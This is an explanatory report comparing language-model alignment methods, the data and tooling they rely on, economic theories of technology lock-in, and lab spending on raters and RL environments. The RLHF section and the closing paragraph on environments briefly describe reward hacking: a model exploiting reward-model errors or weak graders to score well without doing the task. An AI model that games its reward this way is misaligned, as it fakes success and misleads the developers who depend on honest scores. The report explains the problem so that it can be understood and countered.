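# Annotation pipelines, evaluation infrastructure and the choice of alignment methods

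## How are language models aligned, and what has been built to do it?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a very large body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but this training does not make it answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training is the further training that turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with software tools. Aligning a model, in the practical sense AI labs use, means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend, and labs do much of that work in post-training.

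The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs are scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RLHF, the scores come from a second model trained on people's judgments of which answers are better. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 for a broad range of requests. Most of the methods described below change part of their three-step procedure.

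### One prompt through the RLHF pipeline

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers. Asked for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal, a model trained only to predict text might continue with more requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, chose them by a screening test, and had them write good answers to prompts. Training on about 13,000 prompts with such answers produced a model that at least attempts the story.

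Writing good answers is slow, and a story about a bear has no single correct version. People find it much easier to compare two versions than to write an ideal one. So in the second step the fine-tuned model writes stories A and B, and a rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer together form one item of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

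Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, far more than people could read. Developers therefore train a reward model to stand in for the raters. They take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the raters' choices they need a rule connecting scores with choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

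P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose the reward model gives story A a score of 1.5 and story B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Here it is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because only the difference matters, so a reward score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

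The formula gives a probability because raters disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which matches the worked example only by coincidence. In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by the groups they were trained on and 70% of choices by an unseen group.

In the third step the language model writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the language model in small steps so that high-scoring stories become more likely. Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those it was fitted on, and the training will find answers where its errors run in the model's favour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the typical symptoms: repetitive, overlong or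 stylistically exaggerated text that scores well and that people dislike. Such gains from errors in the scoring are known as reward hacking. To restrain it, the training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drift:

r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p₀(answer))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, p₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the model has become 7.4 times as likely to write a particular story, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.1 the story loses 0.2 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

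The procedure produced InstructGPT, whose answers raters preferred to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons of the improved model's answers. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, the field's working assumption is that preference data should be on-policy. This means that the answers raters compare should come from the model in training or a closely related one, since different models write differently.

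### How later methods change the pipeline

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the preference data and removes the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a known exact formula for the model that maximises reward minus the drift penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability, p₀, by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that the new probabilities, p, sum to one for each prompt. Solving for the reward gives β × log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that term cancels, and developers can fit the language model directly to the raters' choices. With β at 0.1, a 73% preference for story A over story B requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Over a story of 200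 words, this is about 5% per word. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries and single-turn dialogue without using reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model instead of people to judge answers. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), developed at Anthropic, a model answers a provocative prompt twice, and a language model chooses the better answer by a principle from a short written list, the "constitution". These choices cover only harmlessness, while human comparisons still cover helpfulness. One reward model learns from both sets of preferences, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) found AI and human feedback about equally good for summaries and dialogue. Getting scores directly from an off-the-shelf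 language model during training, which makes the reward model unnecessary, did better than the paper's standard version of RLAIF.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Its roughly 30,000 prompts came from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks and from instructions with checkable constraints. A program can check that the bear story stays under 200 words, for example, but not whether it is any good. Reward models still had a use in training. PPO relies on a "value" model to estimate how much reward to expect, and the runs went best when this model started from an ordinary reward model. Combining the reward model's scores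 with the checker's, however, mostly introduced noise.

Rubrics extend the checking to answers that no program can verify. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's answer) decides which criteria the answer meets. For the bear story the list might require that the bear goes home at the end (weight 1.0), that the story is short (0.7) and that it has a touch of humour (0.3). A long, funny story in which the bear goes home earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point out that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with one criterion. They trained a small model on prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, and tested it on 1,000 held-out prompts:

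- 23.9% when the judge had simply given each training answer a mark from 1 to 10
- 34.8% with the physicians' rubrics
- 35.9% with rubrics that a language model had written from reference answers
- 32.0% with rubrics that a language model had written without them

HealthBench also grades by rubric, which favours a model trained with rubrics. In a separate experiment with a multiple-choice science test, the gain over training with plain marks was smaller, at 7%.

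Rubrics are easy to use with earlier alignment methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how developers can feed the total rubric score into the usual penalised objective or use it to sort answers into preferred and rejected pairs for DPO. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the grader.

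Developers often combine these methods in one model. *Tulu 3* used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, because a correctness check does little to measure helpfulness, safety or tone.

### Three methods that depart further

In debate, two AI models argue against each other and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. In their proposal, a human picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.

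Process supervision scores each step of a model's reasoning, while outcome supervision scores only the final result. A reward model usually scores the steps, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that training this model requires judgments of individual steps.

Part of the reward could also come from a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept such as deception in the model's internal activations. Training would then no longer depend only on what the model writes.

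### What labs have built, and which methods can use it

Six kinds of asset have been developed to support these methods, including the four described here. Raters are contractors and domain experts, often supplied by specialist vendors, whose work can cost a lab hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Preference datasets record judgments of model answers. Two public examples are PRISM, which covers the judgments of 1,500 people in 75 countries on answers from 21 models, and UltraFeedback, which contains only AI judgments. Reward models are trained to score answers. Training software handles the sampling, scoring and updating, often across hundreds of processors, and one widely used library, TRL, supports both PPO and DPO.

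The newer infrastructure consists of graders and RL environments. The graders are checking programs and LLM judges with their rubrics. An RL environment combines a task, a simulated workplace or set of tools, and a grader so that a model can practise. Developers use benchmarks to compare finished models. In arena-style benchmarks, people or LLM judges choose between two models' answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which is also used in RLHF, can turn those choices into a ranking.

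The table shows which assets each method can use. "Yes" means the method can use the asset largely as it is, "partly" means it needs new labels, new code or a different use of the asset, and "no" means the asset has no direct role. For preference datasets, "yes" assumes the answers come from a closely related model.

| Method | Raters | Preference datasets | Reward models | Training software | Graders and environments | Benchmarks |
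|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly: checks can sort answers into pairs | yes |
| DPO | yes | yes | no | yes | partly: checks can sort answers into pairs | yes |
| RLAIF | partly: helpfulness labels, principles | partly: mixed with AI labels | partly: retrained on AI labels | yes | yes | yes |
| Verifiable rewards | partly: writing tasks and answers | no | partly: starting point for the value model | yes | yes | yes, and as training tasks |
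| Rubrics | partly: writing criteria | partly: source of criteria | partly: scoring single criteria | yes | yes | yes, and as training tasks |
| Debate | partly: judging arguments | no | partly: retrained as judge | partly: two models taking turns | partly: LLM judge in place of a person | partly: final answers only |
| Process supervision | partly: marking steps | no | partly: retrained on steps | partly: a score for each step | partly: checking where a step leads | partly: final answers only |
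| Internal signals | partly: labelling examples for the probe | partly: text for fitting the probe | no | partly: activations must be read out | partly: tasks, but not graders | partly: outputs only |

When only part of the data or tooling for a method exists, the amount of work remaining can vary widely. Process supervision needs labels for each step, but public datasets mostly record final answers. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes two ways to get the missing labels. Experts can mark every step by hand, which is slow and expensive. Alternatively, a program can have the model continue many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer, which an ordinary answer checker can verify.

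RLHF, DPO, RLAIF, verifiable rewards and rubrics can each reuse several existing assets unchanged, and all five use much the same training software. Debate, process supervision and internal signals have no unqualified "yes" in the table. Labs use the first group heavily and the second much less. This may be because the first group suits the equipment labs have already paid for. The same pattern would also appear if the second group had worked less well when researchers tried it, or if labs had held back for safety reasons.

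## What would it mean for infrastructure to lock in a method?

If labs keep using RLHF and closely related methods because those methods suit the infrastructure they already have, their choice depends on history as well as on the methods' current merits. Economists call this path dependence. Lock-in is its strong form, in which earlier choices keep a method in use even though a better one is available. Both ideas come from studies of technologies such as typewriters and railways, and economists still disagree about how often lock-in occurs.

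### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault in a typewriter that Christopher Sholes applied to patent in 1867. The typebars, the arms that carry the letters, jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, and Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. Remington took over production in 1873 and nearly completed the present layout within months. Sales were slow, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars, which did not need the layout, were coming onto the market. One rival keyboard had a home row of ten letters that are enough to spell over 70% of English words.

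QWERTY still became the standard by the mid-1890s. David's explanation starts with touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. A typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire people trained on it. David calls this dependence between machines and skills technical interrelatedness. Each additional QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, and each additional QWERTY typist gave offices more reason to buy QWERTY machines, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread. Finally, manufacturers adapted to typists because retraining people was expensive and changing keys was cheap. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

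### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur showed how little it takes to start such a process. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a model, later published in a much-cited 1989 article, in which people arrive one at a time, choose technology A or B, and keep it. Each person has a preference but also benefits from the earlier users of whichever technology they choose, because those users' experience has improved it. Suppose that one group values A at 10 plus the number of A users, and B at 8 plus the number of B users. The other group values A at 8 plus the number of A users, and B at 10 plus the number of B users. Both groups are equally large and arrive in random order.

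The first arrivals follow their own taste. If four of the first five happen to prefer A, then A has four users and B has one. The next person prefers B, but now values A at 8 + 4 = 12 and B at 10 + 1 = 11, and so picks A. Everyone after that also picks A, whatever their taste, and the gap widens with each choice. The general condition for a B-lover to choose A is

8 + (users of A) > 10 + (users of B)

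which holds once A leads by more than 2. The same is true for B with the letters exchanged.

Before that point the lead moves up or down by one at random, like a running count of heads minus tails. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the two thresholds as absorbing barriers, from which the process never returns. At a lead of 2, people who prefer the trailing technology are indifferent. If they follow their own taste, the market locks in at a lead of 3. This takes nine adopters on average, but in a quarter of cases it takes only three. A and B are equally likely to win. Small subsidies cannot reverse the result later, because when A leads by 20, even someone who prefers B gains 18 more from A.

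In this version neither technology is better for everyone, so the outcome is arbitrary but not clearly wasteful. *Path Dependence*, Puffert's review of the field, reproduces a second case from Arthur's 1989 article, in which all adopters have the same tastes and the worse technology wins. A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, 11 to each of the next ten, and so on. B is worth only 4 to each of the first ten, but its value rises by 3 with every ten adopters. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. Over 100 adopters, A yields 1,450 in total, while B would have yielded 1,750.

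### When is lock-in a mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that anyone who knew those payoffs could profit from correcting the outcome. Suppose a company owned technology B. It could win the first ten adopters with a subsidy of slightly over 6 each and the next ten with slightly over 3 each. After a little more than 90 in total, B would attract users without further subsidy, and the extra 300 it creates would easily cover what the company spent. The owner of A might subsidise too, but has less to gain. The worse technology can therefore win only if adopters lack foresight and nobody who knows better can act on it.

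Liebowitz and Margolis therefore distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time, and changing course now costs too much. In the third, people fail to take a better course that is or was known and feasible, and whose benefits exceed all the costs of change. They call this third degree remediable and consider only it inefficient. In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reserve the word "lock-in" for cases in which superior alternatives exist, are known and are not costly to adopt. By their standard, a lab that keeps RLHF because a change would cost more than it gained is behaving sensibly, even though its history explains its choice.

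They also disputed the facts about typewriters. David had relied on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and Puffert agrees that the experiments behind the dramatic claims were dubious. A later test for the US government compared typists retrained on Dvorak with equally able typists who received extra QWERTY practice. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, the Dvorak group needed 100 hours to regain its old speed and then showed no advantage. Puffert reports other estimates of Dvorak's advantage that range from 2% to about 10%. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) concludes that the layout was as close as its designers could have come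 in 1873 to an optimal solution to a temporary problem. QWERTY is still a fair example of history shaping a standard, but there is little good evidence that it was an expensive mistake.

Laboratory evidence also supports the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case in which market participants stayed with an inferior product.

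Britain's coal wagons are harder for the sceptics to explain. The railways used very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old stock had gone. The small wagons disappeared only after the Second World War, when the state nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

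An AI lab is more like the nationalised railway than the divided one. It controls its own preference data, reward models and training code, so it can change them together, and it keeps the later benefits of an early investment, as the owner of B would. Failure to coordinate is therefore a weak explanation for lock-in inside one lab, though a stronger one for tools that many labs share. Within a single lab, poor foresight is a more plausible explanation. Puffert points out that it is especially common with new and unproven techniques, and a lab can hardly know how well an untried alignment method will work on its next model.

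### Why past spending should not bind a lab

Suppose a new alignment method is worth $4 million more than the current one for each generation of models, and switching to it costs $12 million. Over two generations, the lab gains $8 million and pays $12 million, so it loses $4 million by switching. Over three it breaks even, and over four it comes out $4 million ahead.

This calculation leaves out what the lab has already spent on the old method. If the lab has spent 100 on raters and reward models, that money is a sunk cost. It is gone whether the lab stays or switches, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The 12 is a switching cost, which the lab can still avoid by staying with the old method.

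Discounting can change the answer, because money later is worth less than money now. Under the rule in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, the discounted value of the gains must exceed the switching cost. If the lab discounts by 20% per generation and each gain arrives at the end of its generation, four gains of 4 are worth only about 10.4 today. That is less than the switching cost, so the lab should stay. *Disruption Costs, Learning by Doing, and Technology* (2015) reaches a related result with a formal model, in which a firm sometimes keeps an old technology over a better one, and prefers the one that pays earlier when two technologies have the same social value.

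Uncertainty has a similar effect. Without discounting, if the new method has only an even chance of working, its expected gain over four generations falls from 16 to 8, again less than 12. But suppose a pilot study costs 1 and reveals whether the method works. The lab then has an even chance of a net gain of 4, worth 2 on average, which exceeds the pilot's cost. A lab that declines to switch may therefore be acting reasonably, but it is harder to defend never running a cheap test of a promising method on these grounds.

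Past spending can still matter because of what it bought. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm will rationally keep inferior equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. Preference data can wear out too, because they work best when the answers being compared come from the current model or a close relative. If the lab would have to spend 9 on fresh comparisons that only the old method needs, switching costs only 3 extra and pays for itself within one generation.

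### How infrastructure can still bind

Infrastructure locks in a method most directly by making it hard to switch. A lab that changes alignment methods needs new labels and new training code, uses computing time on early runs that fail, and may produce one model that is weaker than it would have been. Switching is harder when existing assets are specialised to the old method. Preference data, for instance, are of no direct use to a lab that moves to process supervision. Replacing one component also often means adjusting others, because the reward model depends on the instructions that raters received and the training settings depend on the reward model.

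Accumulated skill may last longer than any dataset. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light-water reactors came to dominate civilian nuclear power, although experts considered other designs better, because the US Navy had first developed them heavily for submarines. By the time the alternatives were ready, light water had a large head start. In a lab, the equivalent is engineers' knowledge of how strong to make the drift penalty and what early reward hacking looks like. The first rough version of a new method then has to compete with an old method that has been tuned for years. Organisations also accumulate routines. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares the information channels and codes that an organisation needs to highly durable capital assets. Rater guidelines and procedures for approving a model's release would fit this description,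 and they can survive a complete replacement of the software.

Shared standards also tie labs to a method, and no single lab controls them. A lab that uses the same data formats and training libraries as everyone else can hire people who already know them and can easily adopt outside improvements. It loses some of these advantages if it uses different ones. Benchmarks that everyone reports might similarly concentrate research.

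Finally, managers may honour sunk costs even though they should not. A manager who built a large rater programme may argue for keeping it because the lab has spent so much on it, or because abandoning it would look like admitting an error. In the four-generation example, following that argument leaves the lab 4 worse off before discounting. An outsider would have trouble detecting the mistake, since the manager can usually point to real switching costs as well.

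### The hardware lottery

In all these cases, someone could in principle compare the old method with the new one. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, describes a more awkward case, where the available tools prevent people from seeing that an idea is good. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

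Hooker's main example is the neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the field did not widely accept deep networks, which have many layers, until decades later. Ordinary processors (CPUs) were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications these networks require. Graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

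Software had a similar influence. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules and made neural networks cumbersome to write. Hooker also gives a more recent case, the capsule network, a design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with chips designed for it, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to test. Liebowitz and Margolis had likewise complained that no evidence could prove or refute the claim that electric cars might now be superior if manufacturers had developed them since 1900. The neural network case is stronger because the missing hardware eventually arrived, and neural networks then worked.

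Alignment methods mostly run on the same processors, so any lottery among them would depend on the available labels, reward models and training code. These are easier to supply than a new chip, which Hooker says typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Even so, when an alternative to RLHF performs poorly in an experiment, the method may be weak, or it may have had too few labels and too little tuning. A fair test would give both methods comparable data and engineering effort.

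People working on AI safety have also looked for lock-in among research paths. In one early online discussion, a participant worried that researchers would get used to writing reward functions by hand, supported by software libraries and textbook chapters, while methods that learn the reward from people stayed obscure and hard to start using. They considered this a weak form of lock-in, because researchers would probably switch if the alternative proved clearly better. Labs did adopt learned reward models with RLHF, and later returned to hand-written checks for tasks with verifiable answers, so at least in this case neither approach shut out the other.

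### Four tests for lock-in

Distinguishing lock-in from the two rival explanations, better performance and safety concerns, requires looking at who changes method and when. The table lists four observations that lock-in should produce and shows whether the other two explanations also predict them.

| Observation | Under lock-in | If labs simply choose what performs better | If labs avoid an alternative for safety reasons |
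|---|---|---|---|
| Methods that reuse existing assets spread faster than equally good ones that do not | yes | no | only if the slower method also seems riskier |
| Newcomers switch before incumbents | yes, unless shared standards bind both | no | only if newcomers worry less |
| Adoption lags behind good evidence | yes | only while labs check the evidence | yes |
| A method spreads once its missing asset becomes cheap | yes | yes, if the cheaper asset also improves results | no |

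Equally good methods are hard to find for a comparison, because a method that reuses existing assets will usually have had more experiments and tuning than one that doesn't, and may really perform better by the time anyone compares them. Even if the two performed equally well, preferring the one that is cheaper to set up would be harmless path dependence, unless the other method's future benefits outweighed its extra cost.

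New labs can help show whether infrastructure locks in a method, because they have no old pipeline to protect. Suppose a new lab could build the old kind of pipeline for 10 or the new kind for 12. It would recover the extra 2 in one generation, whereas an incumbent with a switching cost of 12 would need more than three generations to come out ahead. If only performance mattered, both would switch at the same time. But newcomers may also follow shared standards. New railway lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. A new AI lab that hires staff from older labs and relies on public training libraries may likewise copy the established method, so shared standards could still be causing lock-in even if newcomers don't switch early.

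The delay between evidence and adoption is hard to measure, mainly because it is difficult to decide when the evidence became good. A result from a small model on a mathematics benchmark gives a lab limited reason to change how it trains its largest assistant, so some delay is normal whatever the explanation. The fairest comparison is with the time labs took to adopt another method that had similar evidence and fit their existing infrastructure. A longer delay would suggest either lock-in or caution about safety, and what labs said and tested in the meantime may help to tell which.

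Increased use of a method after the labels or software it lacked become cheaper is the weakest evidence for lock-in. Buyers generally buy more of something when its price falls, and cheaper labels also let a lab collect more of them, which can make the method itself work better. It is more informative if labs still do not use the method once these assets are cheap, because a shortage of them was then probably not what held it back.

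## How much do labs spend on raters and data, and how long does it last?

Labs get much of their human judgment from data vendors, which recruit raters and experts, manage their work and sell the results. Mercor, which began in 2023 as a hiring tool, is now one of the largest. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from developers of large general-purpose models. Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

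Mercor was still growing quickly at the end of the half-year. Its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). That puts June's revenue at about $167 million, compared with an average of about $102 million a month over the half-year. These figures are gross, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the contractors who do the work, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting.

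Handshake, a job site for college graduates that recently began selling AI training work, has grown even faster. Its annualised revenue from that work rose from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year, according to The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Two older rivals, Scale AI and Surge AI, are private and publish no accounts. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025, which implies a value of about $29 billion for the whole company, though the price also reflected the staff Meta hired as part of the deal.

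These company totals mix preference comparisons with rubrics, expert-written tasks and RL environments. They show that labs spend billions of dollars a year on data from people, but not how much of that money goes to RLHF.

### The data bill beside the computing bill

Labs spend far more on computing than on raters and data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. OpenAI expected training costs of over $9 billion in 2025 and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. The company's audited accounts for 2025, first reported in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), show total spending of $34 billion. About $19 billion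 of that went to research and development, including costs other than computing, according to 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026).

OpenAI's forecast for training data is much smaller. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* puts it at $500 million for one year, falling later to $200 million. The forecast may include licensed text as well as raters' work, but $500 million is still only 10% of the 2024 computing estimate and less than 3% of the 2026 training forecast. OpenAI expects the gap to widen. The Decoder reported a later projection in which training expenses reach nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

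Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the same six months, all of Mercor's model-developing customers together paid it about $560 million, or about 6% of that amount. The filing lists Anthropic's figure among the costs of a business with $16 billion in half-year revenue, and serving customers takes a great deal of computing, so the figure is not a research budget. Anthropic also buys data from vendors other than Mercor, but adjusting for either point would still leave data the smaller expense.

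The leading labs could afford to replace their preference data if a better method required it. They already pay for many experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The final runs took about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Trying a new alignment method would add little to such a budget.

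A data contract takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, so a contract of $2 million a quarter would add nearly 6% to that. Changing method also takes time, because a lab that pays a vendor for data needs several weeks, and some practice, to get data that improve a model.

### A preference-data contract, week by week

Lambert, who has bought such data, describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000, with deliveries spread over six weeks. The lab first has to find a willing vendor. Good vendors have more demand than they can staff, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

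The two sides then agree on long, written instructions for the raters, which cover corner cases and rank qualities that conflict. For the story about the bear, the instructions might specify whether raters should prefer a funny story that runs over the requested length or a dull one that keeps to it. The vendor also has to schedule the raters. Work in mathematics or programming has to be booked weeks ahead, and a lab cannot always postpone it after deciding that its next model would be a better source of answers.

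Raters now compare answers from the lab's model, and the vendor delivers the results each week. The first weeks are mainly for calibration. The lab reads the comparisons and revises the instructions where raters have misunderstood them. It throws away a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the lab hopes to see the data improving its model.

If the six batches cost the same and the lab discards the first two, it has spent about $167,000 on calibration, and each comparison it keeps has cost 1.5 times the contract price. Lambert thinks labs have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

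This waste depends heavily on the lab's own preparation. Its training code and evaluations must be ready before the first batch arrives, or it can't tell the vendor what to change. A team doing this for the first time may reach the last weeks without any clear improvement and still have to collect comparisons of answers from a model it doesn't trust. An experienced RLHF team gets more from the same $500,000. If that team moved to another kind of label, it would keep its experience with vendors but would have to write new instructions and repeat calibration, so the first contract for any new method is likely to waste more than later ones.

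According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead of buying human comparisons. This is consistent with lock-in among older labs, but newcomers also have less money and less access to good vendors, which would give them a reason to choose AI feedback even if no older lab were locked in.

### Why the comparisons go stale

Preference data need to be roughly on-policy because a reward model learns only from the differences between the answers that raters compared. Suppose that a very simple reward model scores stories by

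r = a × S + b × P

where S is 1 if the bear makes friends with the seal and 0 if the model forgets the seal, P measures how plain the prose is, and training has to find the weights a and b. For stories A and B, the difference in scores that goes into the Bradley-Terry formula is

a × (S_A − S_B) + b × (P_A − P_B)

The old model often leaves the seal out, and its stories are all similarly plain. When raters compare these stories, the second term is therefore close to zero whatever the value of b. Their choices show that a should be large but give almost no information about b.

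The next model always includes the seal, so its stories differ mainly in their prose, and some are painfully ornate. The first term is now zero and the difference depends entirely on b, which the old comparisons barely constrained. If b is slightly negative, reinforcement learning will push the model towards ornate stories. Raters would have objected at once, but nobody asked them to compare such stories. A real reward model has billions of weights and no labelled features, but it is also unreliable on differences that its training pairs rarely contained.

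The same problem can arise before the next model generation, because reinforcement learning changes how the model writes. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, so that later raters saw answers from improved versions. Lambert cites research in which such on-policy data worked better than popular public datasets that pool answers from many models, but he also says the need for it is not well documented. Old comparisons probably lose value gradually, since they still contain correct information about faults the new model shares with the old one.

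Other records last longer. An answer that an expert wrote gives the model an example to imitate, and its usefulness does not depend on which mistakes the current model makes. Prompts last too, because a lab can give an old prompt to a new model and ask raters to compare the new answers.

Because preference data goes stale, a lab that changes method saves the cost of the next round of comparisons. This makes the data less likely to lock a lab into its current method. A lab that uses AI feedback saves less, because a language model can judge new answers without a six-week contract.

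### Tasks and environments age differently

RL environments have become another large purchase. In a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They also interviewed 18 people at environment startups, newer labs and leading labs. The prices they gathered vary widely, and the table lists them beside Lambert's preference-data contract.

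| Purchase | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small preference-data contract, about six weeks | about $500,000 | Lambert |
| Environment contract | often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Good copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task with its grader | mostly $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |

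One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. A $300,000 environment with 300 tasks, for example, adds $1,000 to the price of each task. Programming environments more often contain a single task, because setting up a code repository is cheap.

The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a lab uses about $2,400 of computing per task during training. If a lab can buy 1,000 tasks at $500 each or 1,000 better ones at $2,000 each, the totals with computing are $2.9 million and $4.4 million. Assuming all the better tasks work, the cheaper set is better value only if more than about two thirds of its tasks work equally well. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this argument, since a high computing estimate makes expensive tasks look like better value. But the interviewees,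 some of whom buy rather than sell, also put quality first. Their main worry was reward hacking, because a task with a weak grader can teach the model to cheat.

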